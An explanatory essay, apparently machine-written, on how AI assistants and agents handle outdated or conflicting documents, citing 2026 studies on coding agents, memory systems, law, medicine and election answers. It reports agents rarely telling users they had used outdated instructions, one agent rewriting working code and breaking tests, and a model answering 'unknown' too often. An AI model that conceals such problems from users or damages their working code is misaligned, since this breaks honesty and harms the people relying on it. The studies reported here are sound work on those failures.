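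The assistant needs less evidence that a manual is outdated to justify a note to staff than to justify a warning to customers. Suppose 400 customers a month ask about the valve and a wrong answer costs each of them £2 on average. If checking the manual takes £5 worth of staff time and the correction prevents the whole loss, one note is worthwhile when the chance that the manual is outdated exceeds £5 ÷ (400 × £2), or about 0.6%. If a warning costs each customer 5p in reading time and helps a third of them avoid the loss, it is worthwhile when the chance exceeds £0.05 ÷ (£2 ÷ 3), or 7.5%. These figures are invented, but the gap will usually be large because staff only have to correct the text once, whereas every customer who asks has to read the warning.

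The middle course works less well in some cases. Suppose the online shop tells its assistant to answer only from help page C, and the customer who bought on 2 March pastes in the sentence from policy B that gives 60 days. If the assistant answers "30 days, according to our page last updated on 2 April", it has followed the first two steps but made matters worse, because C's date is later than B's and makes the wrong rule look current. The assistant should name a date only if it shows when the rule applied, and C has no such date. The shop issued both texts, and its instruction determines which one the assistant reads but doesn't determine how long the customer has to return the item. The assistant should say that the two texts disagree and that the shop's staff need to confirm the return period before the customer gives up on the return.

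A warning is also too weak when the customer may act at once and the harm would be serious. If an old manual gave the wrong steps for a gas leak, the assistant should send the customer to the emergency number instead of reciting the steps with a date attached. OpenAI's root rules and Anthropic's constitution both allow this because they limit what an operator can ask for when someone's safety is at stake. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had put less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining what root rules are for, although most of the key elements remain.

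Some operators will forbid any mention of other editions, perhaps because earlier warnings confused people. The assistant can still give the manual's date and explain that it can answer only from that text, which is enough to prompt a careful customer to look further. It should not claim that no other edition exists.

The last step also requires a place to send the note. Under the October 2026 edition, models should make errors and risks visible to the people who oversee them, but a model in a customer chat usually has only the customer to tell, and the customer can't replace the old manual. An operator can fix this with little effort by adding a tool that files a report or a label that staff can search for in the logs.

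### Two policies in one prompt

The assistant's own instructions can conflict in the same way. Operators tend to add text to a system prompt more readily than they remove it. Suppose the shop's prompt has included the sentence "Customers can return items within 30 days" since 2024. In February 2026, an employee adds "Customers can return items within 60 days" near the top and leaves the old sentence in place.

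OpenAI's rule on superseded instructions resembles the legal maxim that later law displaces earlier law. The rule doesn't help here because it compares messages, and both sentences are in the same message. Ranking them by authority doesn't help either, because they have the same level. If the model went by position, it might choose the old sentence, because the employee put the new one first. In experiments with conflicting passages, the better order differed from one model to another, so an operator can't rely on the model to prefer whichever comes last.

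Putting the new policy in a later message wouldn't solve the problem either, because the model would then make the mistake of always using the newest policy and apply 60 days to everyone.

Under Anthropic's constitution, when two operator instructions conflict and one is more permissive and the other more cautious, Claude should lean toward the cautious one. This makes sense for permissions, such as whether the assistant may discuss a dangerous subject. For the return period, it is unclear which figure is the cautious one, because 30 days protects the shop from refunds it doesn't owe and 60 days protects customers from losing refunds they are due.

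Under the 2025 edition of the Spec, instructions in a prompt count only if they appear as unquoted plain text. If the shop pastes in both policies as quoted documents, they are only information, and the model has to judge which one applies. Adding "follow the policies below" makes both of them instructions.

The assistant can't easily ask the shop which instruction it meant. OpenAI points out that a model used through its programming interface can't tell whether there is a user distinct from the developer. A question about the shop's two policies would probably reach a customer who has seen neither. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition tells the model to cover all the possibilities where it can when a request is ambiguous. If the two instructions have no dates, the best available reply to the first customer is that the shop's instructions give two different periods, that the item is too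 old for one but not the other, and that staff must confirm which applies. If the 60-day instruction included "for purchases from 1 March 2026" and the 30-day one included "for purchases before 1 March 2026", the assistant could answer both customers without help.

Operators can prevent most of this by treating the prompt as an official document with versions. To compare Anthropic's prompts, Willison had an AI coding tool put them in a version-control system, which records each change to a file, and date each entry to the day Anthropic published that prompt. He could then see each change line by line. A shop that kept its own prompt this way would see in February that someone had added a line about 60 days and removed nothing. It could then ask its assistant about the purchase of 20 February before any customer did.

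## When the assistant acts on a document or keeps its own notes of it

A customer who gets a wrong answer can question it before acting on it. The customer loses that chance when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task itself by running commands, editing files or making payments. If an agent follows a superseded procedure, someone may have to undo the result. The document can also change while the agent works, so a rule it read correctly in the morning may no longer apply in the afternoon.

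An outdated internal wiki contributed to a fault on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon stated that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from the wiki. It blamed user error and systems that let the error spread too far, rather than AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw an internal document listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Neither account describes the advice.

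### Where old text gets in

| What the agent relies on | How it goes out of date | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A summary it stored last month | The issuer changes the rule | The original document |
| A cached page | The publisher edits the page after the cache copied it | A direct request to the publisher's site |
| An instruction file in a code project | Developers change the code but not the file | The code |
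| A manual for another release | The user runs an older or newer version | The version number of the installed program |
| Training memory | A new version comes out after the training cutoff | The official list of releases |

The version filter for software manuals fixes the fourth problem only if the agent first checks which release is installed. Most of the 2026 evidence on agents comes from programming, where researchers can record every command an agent runs and test whether the resulting program works.

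### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI read an instruction file, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. Developers use this file to describe how to build, test and change the project. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 356 public projects in which a checker flagged 23% for instruction files that referred to missing code.

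Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file called for one convention and the existing code followed another, such as two ways of reporting progress messages. They had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI seldom mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs it changed working code to fit the file, and 17 of those runs broke the project's original tests.

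This is probably because the software passes the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Rules like OpenAI's rank tool output below instructions, so an old description of the code outranks the code itself.

Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence told the agents to follow the code when it conflicted with the file and to report each inconsistency. Every project passed its tests. But the file was the outdated one in all 40 projects. If a team has just adopted a new standard and not yet converted its old code, the same sentence would make the agent copy the old style.

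An outdated instruction can also waste effort without spoiling the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from active open-source projects and had two Claude models fix 22 bugs. They ran each task with the instruction unchanged, with it corrected, and with it removed, for 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

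| Outdated instruction | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file the tasks did not need | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The software still reported success because the agents had added a second command to shorten the output, and that command finished normally. As a result, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the old command.

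In 133 runs the agents used an outdated path, but they told the user about it in only 21 of them. The task did not ask the agents to correct the file, and none did so or suggested it, so the next agent would find the same wrong line. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a score based only on finished tasks would have missed all of this.

### Old packages and deprecated interfaces

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that other developers publish and revise. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks that called for a package without naming one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose a version that excluded the latest release in 29% of runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on code, has no command that fetches the latest version, and both agents excluded the latest release in every run involving it. They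 rarely did so where such a command exists. Looking a version up didn't always help, since DeepSeek twice consulted a search index that was out of date.

YUL is a program that intercepts the agent's edit, compares each version with the official registry, and blocks the edit until the agent corrects it. With YUL, Opus ended on the latest release in 93% of its affected runs and DeepSeek in 96%. The model can't skip the check because it runs outside the model. But in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that the correction was a malicious instruction, because the correction named releases newer than the model's training data. Opus raised no such suspicion. Claude Code tells its model to treat these messages as coming from the user.

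Using the latest release is also wrong for some projects. One task involved a program for a very old version of Java, and both agents usually chose an older release of the Kotlin language that still supported it. The researchers counted those choices as outdated, although a newer release would not have suited the project.

Agents also use deprecated interfaces, such as functions due for removal. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), 8.5% of the programs written by the model alone worked but used deprecated interfaces. That share was 3.7% when the model could retrieve documentation for the right version, and 29.3% with a memory method. But the memory method also produced more working programs that used only current interfaces than the model alone did (45.1% against 22.0%).

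Adapting a program to a new release is harder than choosing a version number. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades that broke existing code, and the best agent repaired 100 of them. Agents often left the affected code unchanged or preserved behaviour that the new release no longer supported. Telling them to read the migration documentation, update the code and test it raised the success rates of the two best agents by 15.0% and 6.1% in relative terms.

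### Notes that a later event makes wrong

The notes an agent keeps about a user between conversations can become false without anyone contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a bicycle commute.

Their benchmark, published in May 2026, has 400 such scenarios within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each scenario, it asks three things:

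1. Does the old fact still hold?
2. Can the assistant help with a request that wrongly assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day"?
3. Can it help with a request that depends on the new fact but mentions neither, such as a commuting plan for this week?

The scores below are averages over two kinds of scenario. In one, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one. In the other, as with the broken leg, it concerns a different fact that affects the old one.

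| System | Old fact questioned | Old fact assumed | New fact needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually tell that a fact was out of date, but it mostly went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

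Existing memory software often failed to retire an outdated note even after finding it. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, found the outdated note in 60.5% of cases when searching for related notes, but classified only 3.3% of those outdated notes as needing an update. CUPMEM, the researchers' own design, keeps, replaces or retires each related note, or marks it unresolved, when new information arrives. This accounts for its large gain on requests that assume the old fact, although it was still weak at applying the new fact unprompted.

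*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (October 2026) measured the harm from leaving an obsolete note beside its correction. Two models received four numbered statements, with the instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the correct statement came with three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and every new error repeated the obsolete fact.

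When one note changes, other notes that depend on it may need checking. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, for example, the assistant's restaurant suggestions need checking too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026, *PACMI*) describe software that links each note to the notes that support it. When new evidence replaces a note, the software follows the links and labels each affected note "needs verification", "historical only" or "superseded". It keeps unaffected notes "active" and deletes nothing.

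The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the strongest alternative. The largest share of the gain came from a check for outdated assumptions in the question. Removing that check raised errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions from 3 to 50. Following the links mattered less, as removing that step raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six earlier notes, and the researchers supplied the links, which a deployed agent would have to work out.

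One of the alternatives rewrote old notes in place. It answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past, because it had overwritten the earlier facts.

### What carries over to official documents

These tests mostly concern facts about users, and *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* uses invented facts. None of the three evaluates an agent on a law, a company policy or a product manual.

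Changes to official documents should be easier to detect than changes in facts about a user, because issuers usually publish a new rule with a date, while people rarely announce that an old fact about them has lapsed. But choosing between versions of an official document is harder. A user's latest address replaces the previous one for almost every purpose, whereas the shop's policy A still governs purchases made before 1 March 2026. None of PACMI's four labels fits policy A well, because it is superseded for new purchases and active for old ones. An agent would need to record which purchases each policy covers instead of giving each policy a single label.

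Notes that depend on other notes probably cause the same trouble with official documents. Suppose the shop's agent applied policy A to the second customer and noted "must return by 1 April". If the agent later corrected its note about the return period to 60 days, the old deadline would stay in place unless the agent had recorded where it came from.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

Software can apply a rule such as "the highest version number wins" without asking the model. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, a June 2026 paper, makes the case for this approach. The model listed every stored statement that matched the question, and a line of code then picked the one with the highest number. On average, this was 10.8 points more accurate than having the model answer directly from the same retrieved text.

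The paper now has a different title and a narrower conclusion. Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested the two changes separately in the revised version, *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*. The model scored 67.2% when it answered directly, 76.0% when it first listed the matching statements and then picked the newest itself, and 78.0% when it listed them and code picked the newest. Most of the gain therefore came from listing the candidates first, and the fixed rule added only about 2 points. The full method showed no advantage on 45 questions about dated chat histories, where it got 26 right and answering directly got 29. The researchers limit their claim to questions about the current value in data with explicit version markers.

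Whether deleting outdated notes helps an assistant depends on how accurately the notes are labeled. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested three models with and without the notes marked as outdated. Deleting those notes raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points when all the labels were correct, but lowered it by about 18 points when about half were wrong. Deleting a current fact did more damage than keeping an outdated one. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 40% error rate, deletion still raised accuracy by 10.7 points when the errors left outdated notes in place, but it brought no gain when the errors removed current ones.

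Sometimes no rule can settle the conflict yet. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and nothing showed which was right. The common rule "last write wins" keeps the later report, which is right only by chance. A store that recorded the disagreement flagged it every time and, after a later check settled the matter, gave the right answer in 97.9% of cases. Such caution leaves more conflicts for someone else to decide. The rule-based resolver in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) made 67.8% and 45.3% fewer wrong overwrites than "last write wins" on two benchmarks, but decided fewer cases.

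For official documents, software should make exact comparisons, such as whether a text has changed or a purchase date falls within a stated period. The model is more useful for reading a clause and working out which cases it covers.

### A procedure for a refund agent

The online shop could have its refund agent follow four steps:

1. With every note, store the source, the version or effective dates, the exact wording and the time of retrieval.
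2. At the start of each case, open the source again and look for other current texts on the subject.
3. Just before an irreversible step, fetch the text once more and compare it with the wording used for the decision.
4. If the rule has changed, stop and report both wordings to a person.

Keeping notes current is partly an ordinary engineering problem. An engineer's blog post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends storing each note with the version of its source, then refreshing or flagging the note if the source has changed. The system that stores the source can also send a notice whenever the source changes.

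Suppose the agent read policy A on 10 February and noted only "returns: 30 days". On 10 April, a parcel arrives from the second customer, who bought the item on 2 March, 39 days earlier. The agent follows its note and refuses the refund.

Opening policy A again would not prevent the mistake, because its text hasn't changed and it has no end date. The agent finds policy B only because the second step also includes a search for other texts. B covers purchases from 1 March, so the agent approves the refund. For the first customer, who bought on 20 February, the same search returns both policies, and the agent correctly refuses the refund under A.

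Suppose the agent approves the second customer's refund at 9:00 and the shop sends payments at 17:00. At noon, an employee adds "sale items are excluded" to policy B without saying when the exclusion starts, and the customer's item was on sale. Just before payment, the software finds the new sentence and holds the refund. The exclusion may not cover an item bought in March, so the agent shouldn't apply it without asking staff whether it covers purchases made before 10 April. One answer will settle every refund the agent is holding.

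The software should compare the wording of the rule and ignore the page's date stamp. Otherwise, a new layout like the one on help page C would change the date and stop every payment. The software should also fetch the text from the shop's own document store, since a cached copy could hide a change. A fetch costs a fraction of a penny, so by the earlier calculation for when to check, it is worthwhile even if policies rarely change. Asking staff costs more, so the agent should ask only when the rule differs.

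The payment software should make the comparison, as with YUL, so that the model can't skip it. The software should also send the report itself, because the coding agents rarely told users about outdated instructions. If it records the policy version used for each refund, staff can later find every refund that relied on a faulty text.

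## Law, medicine, elections and customer service

An online shop can settle questions about its returns policy by asking its own staff, and a mistake costs roughly the price of one item. With lawsuits, prescriptions and elections, the assistant's operator usually did not write the rules, and some mistakes are permanent.

| Field | Who settles which version governs | What the wrong version can cost |
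|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and courts where the texts leave doubt | A lost case or a missed deadline |
| Medicine | Each body for its own guideline; clinician and patient for the treatment | Harm to the patient |
| Elections | State legislatures, courts and election officials | A vote |
| Customer service | The company, within its contracts and consumer law | Money, at first the customer's |

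### Overruled court decisions

In the United States and other common-law countries, a court's decision can be a precedent, which judges follow in similar cases until a court with the power to overrule it does so. The overruled opinion stays in legal databases with its wording unchanged and, like an obsolete RFC, has no link to what replaced it.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled an earlier case and asked what each opinion had overruled. The test used 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases, and the later opinions were typically about 17,600 words long. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly and GPT-5 71%, while the other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Some wrong answers named a case that the Court had only discussed, and others named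 one overruled case but missed a second.

The researchers then named the earlier case and asked whether the later one had overruled it. The correct answer was always yes, and the models could also reply "unknown".

| Model | Yes (correct) | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |

GPT-5 was right more often, but its mistakes were more dangerous, because a lawyer who is told "no" may cite a precedent that is no longer good law, while one who is told "unknown" will probably check. Even so, replying "unknown" 131 times about something the Court had written in the text is clearly deferring too much.

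Both models always rejected the reverse claim, that the earlier case had overruled the later one, but they could have done so by comparing the years, which would also have answered the previous question. The tests therefore do not show whether a model can tell an overruled case from one that the Court only limited, a distinction lawyers often have to draw.

A legal search may return an old opinion without the later one that overruled it. A search on courts' deference to federal agencies, for example, will turn up many opinions that rely on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. Lawyers guard against this with citators, databases that list how later courts have treated a decision. A legal assistant should query one before it relies on a precedent, and tell the user if it could not.

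### Old statutes for old events

The superseded text of a statute is often the right one to use, because courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened. The reason for this principle, called non-retroactivity, is that people can only follow the rules that exist when they act.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court hearing a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law generally still governs the guarantee. However, a new provision can apply retroactively to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties better.

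The researchers built their test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 and used the laws the judges cited as the answer key. They gave nine models only the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of the cases, then scored how well the models' choice of provisions and versions matched the court's. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were cases of harmful recency bias, in which the model cited the Code where older law applied.

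The models had the relevant knowledge. They identified which statute a given provision came from 88% to 100% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules on retroactivity. On the old-law cases, a short reminder to consider when the events took place raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to 0.5 and GPT-5.4's, at high reasoning effort, from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.13. The results cover one legal system and one reform, but adding such a reminder to a legal assistant's prompt has little downside.

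Even with the reminder, the assistant needs to search for the text. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models had to name from memory which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and none got more than 61% right.

A new precedent can govern earlier events even when a new statute would not. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that once it applies a new reading of federal law to the parties before it, courts must apply that reading to every case still open on direct review, including cases about events before the ruling. An assistant advising on a 2019 dispute may therefore need both the 2019 statute and a 2026 precedent.

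An assistant can say which version of a law applies when the legislature has named the provision it replaced and the user has given the date of the events. It should state that date in the answer, because a different law may apply on another date. It should refer the user to a lawyer when the result depends on an exception to the rule that laws don't apply retroactively, or on two laws that only appear to conflict.

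### Outdated medical knowledge

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, outdated documents overturned more correct answers in medicine than in any other field it tested. Models can also give outdated advice when they have no document to draw on.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 512 questions on which Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, had changed its verdict in a later review. In 2011, for example, its reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. Eight models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict.

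Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model choosing among three labels at random would pick the outdated one a third of the time. OLMo 2's published training data offers a better clue. The titles of older Cochrane reviews tend to appear in it more often, so a model has more chances to learn the old finding than the new one.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about real changes in clinical guidelines. To distinguish outdated knowledge from guessing, they offered five options: the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the old one 15% of the time and one of the two wrong ones 3% of the time, so most of its wrong answers had once been correct.

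The models' accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model trained to the end of 2025 knows the guidelines of 2024. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as on questions about current guidelines. A doctor or a court may need to know those earlier recommendations when judging past treatment.

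Search tools gave mixed results. With one set of tools, GPT-5's score rose from 80% to 85% on current guidelines and from 38% to 52% on old ones. With another set, its score on current guidelines fell to 77%. In one failure examined, the model had found the right guideline but had also retrieved other web pages, and the researchers attribute the error to conflicts among these sources.

Models can apply a new guideline incompletely even when they are given its evidence. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated the new advice in only 77.9% of its answers. Models left out conditions, misstated how strong a recommendation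 was or applied it to the wrong patients. Two clinicians assessed 300 answers, a sample that deliberately overrepresented difficult cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong. Telling a small model to prioritise the new evidence made it repeat less old advice, but did not significantly improve how fully it applied the new advice.

An assistant should probably quote authoritative documents, with their dates, rather than paraphrase them. If a revised guideline recommends a drug only for patients with a certain condition, a paraphrase could leave out that condition.

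### Two current guidelines that disagree

Two guidelines can conflict even when both are current. MDLinx's *USPSTF vs specialty societies*, an article on cancer screening in older adults, quotes the physician Richard Reitherman, who explains that the bodies issuing advice have the same data but interpret the risks and benefits differently. Such differences are common. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

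When two medical bodies disagree, the publication date does not settle the question, because one body cannot repeal another's advice. In 2021, NICE advised against graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity, for people with chronic fatigue syndrome, but the German institute IQWiG takes a different position. In a case study in *ARCagent* (2026), Grok 4.20 without a search tool described the therapy as established and did not mention NICE's objection. ARCagent, a retrieval system designed to detect such conflicts, found both documents and presented each with its source. The developers chose this example to show their system at its best, but presenting both positions with their sources is a good model for how assistants should answer.

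Childhood vaccination in the United States is a harder case because it involves politics and litigation. Medical groups won a court order halting the Trump administration's modified federal schedule, and the government's appeal was pending when the legal news service Law360 published *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The president then signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children (Law360, *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule, described in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026). *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reports that some pediatricians now steer patients away from the federal health agency's website toward other authoritative ones.

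Which text is authoritative depends on what the parent asks:

- **"What does the federal schedule recommend?"** Only the federal government and the courts can settle this. The assistant has to report the court order and the executive order, with dates, and search for anything later.
- **"Which vaccines does my child's school require?"** State law decides, and neither schedule answers the question by itself.
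- **"Which vaccines should my child have?"** The assistant should name both positions, explain what evidence each body relies on, and suggest talking to the child's doctor. It need not present the two as equally well supported.

An assistant can state with confidence what each medical body currently recommends and leave the choice of treatment to the patient and clinician. If it only said "ask your doctor," it would withhold information that makes the conversation with the doctor more useful.

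### Election rules

The most detailed study of chatbots' election answers before the US midterms is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. The study tested six models on 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary, such as how to vote by mail, and five contained false or misleading claims, which the models usually refuted.

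Of the English answers to the ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something that could cause a voter problems, 6% gave outdated information and 6% were wrong in some other way. Outdated information therefore accounted for about a fifth of the flawed answers and half of the false ones. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, mostly because the models omitted more.

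Some of the outdated answers came from a model using the wrong current year. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions, described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers. ISD queried five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the standing instructions in consumer apps, so ordinary users may see fewer of these errors.

Other answers gave rules that a legislature or court had replaced:

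| State | Old rule that models gave | Rule for the 2026 election | Course that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A wrong or missing date on the envelope can by itself invalidate a mail ballot | It cannot, after a court ruling in 2025 | Write the correct date |
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to resolve a signature mismatch | They have five calendar days | Resolve it within five calendar days |
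| Minnesota | The witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness | Ask a registered Minnesota voter or a notary |

The Arizona error is the most serious. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so the old rule gave voters until 10 November and the new one only until 8 November. All the models except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. The new rule covers only the 2024 to 2026 election cycles, so the old one may apply again afterwards. A document store that had deleted the old rule would then give a deadline that was too early.

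When an assistant cannot tell which version of a deadline or formality governs, it can recommend the course that is valid under both, as in the last column of the table. This takes most voters little extra effort, but it is not enough for everyone. A Minnesotan who knows no registered voter nearby might give up on voting, and a Pennsylvanian who has already posted an undated envelope needs to know the actual rule. In those cases the assistant has to look further or send the voter to the election office.

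ISD chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute, and it asked each question only once per model and language, in June 2026. Its percentages are therefore not estimates for the whole country or for November. Chatbots have also misstated older rules. Fortune (2024) reported a test in which four of five chatbots wrongly stated that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state had allowed registration on election day since 2019.

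Relying on official sources was not enough to prevent errors. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, although government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find. They advise officials to check their websites for outdated pages and old PDFs.

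Developers can also have their assistants give links instead of summaries. According to CyberScoop, Google's AI switched in February 2026 to giving only links for election queries in private browsing mode. This keeps the AI from presenting an old rule as current, but voters must still find the new rule themselves, and some of the linked pages may be outdated. Assistants could also refer voters to official sources more often. States United (2026), a US organisation that works on election policy, examined nearly 1,000 answers and found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

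A lost vote can't be recovered and a call to the election office takes minutes, so by the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile, even a small chance of error justifies a referral. The assistant should still answer first, because some voters will never make the call. De la Fuente and colleagues want models to express more uncertainty about rules that are conditional or have changed recently. The assistant can avoid vague hedging by naming the condition ("this deadline applies only if officials question your signature"), giving the date of the rule, and linking to the office that can confirm it.

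### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months trying to get the difference back. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer had linked to the policy page.

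In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This meant that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and made a misleading statement without taking reasonable care, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

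Air Canada raised three defences, and each failed:

1. **The airline was not liable for what its chatbot told customers.** Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.
2. **Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page.** The airline did not explain why the policy page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
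3. **The terms of its tariff protected it.** The airline described these terms but never produced them, so it had not proved the defence.

The tribunal awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The decision does not explain why the chatbot was wrong, so it is not evidence that the airline had an old policy on file. But its reasoning did not depend on the cause of the error, so it would also apply to a chatbot that repeated a superseded page. Under Rivers's ruling, the policy page still governed bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay because its chatbot had misled a customer about them. An operator that proves which version governs may therefore still be liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

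### Disclaimers and the duty to check

Operators have a reasonable case for shifting some of this risk to users. All assistants make mistakes, and a customer can read a warning and open a link in seconds. If a company had to pay for every mistake, it might replace its assistant with a search box or have it refer every question to staff, and customers would get less help. Some courts have also given weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

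A customer asking a company about its own rules is in a weaker position than that journalist, who had other ways to check. Both texts in *Moffatt* came from the airline, so a customer who found the contradiction would still not have known which one to believe. The company can prevent the error far more easily than its customers can. Adding a link does little to alert people, since readers rarely notice when a reply contradicts the page it cites.

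A better-prepared defence might succeed where Air Canada's failed in *Moffatt*. It is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, no disclaimer was at issue, and the airline's tariff argument failed for lack of evidence. A clear warning beside the answer might make a customer's reliance less reasonable, at least for an unusual or expensive claim. There still appear to be few rulings on chatbots that misstated their operator's policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) argues that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for such errors, and traces the legal risk to *Moffatt*.

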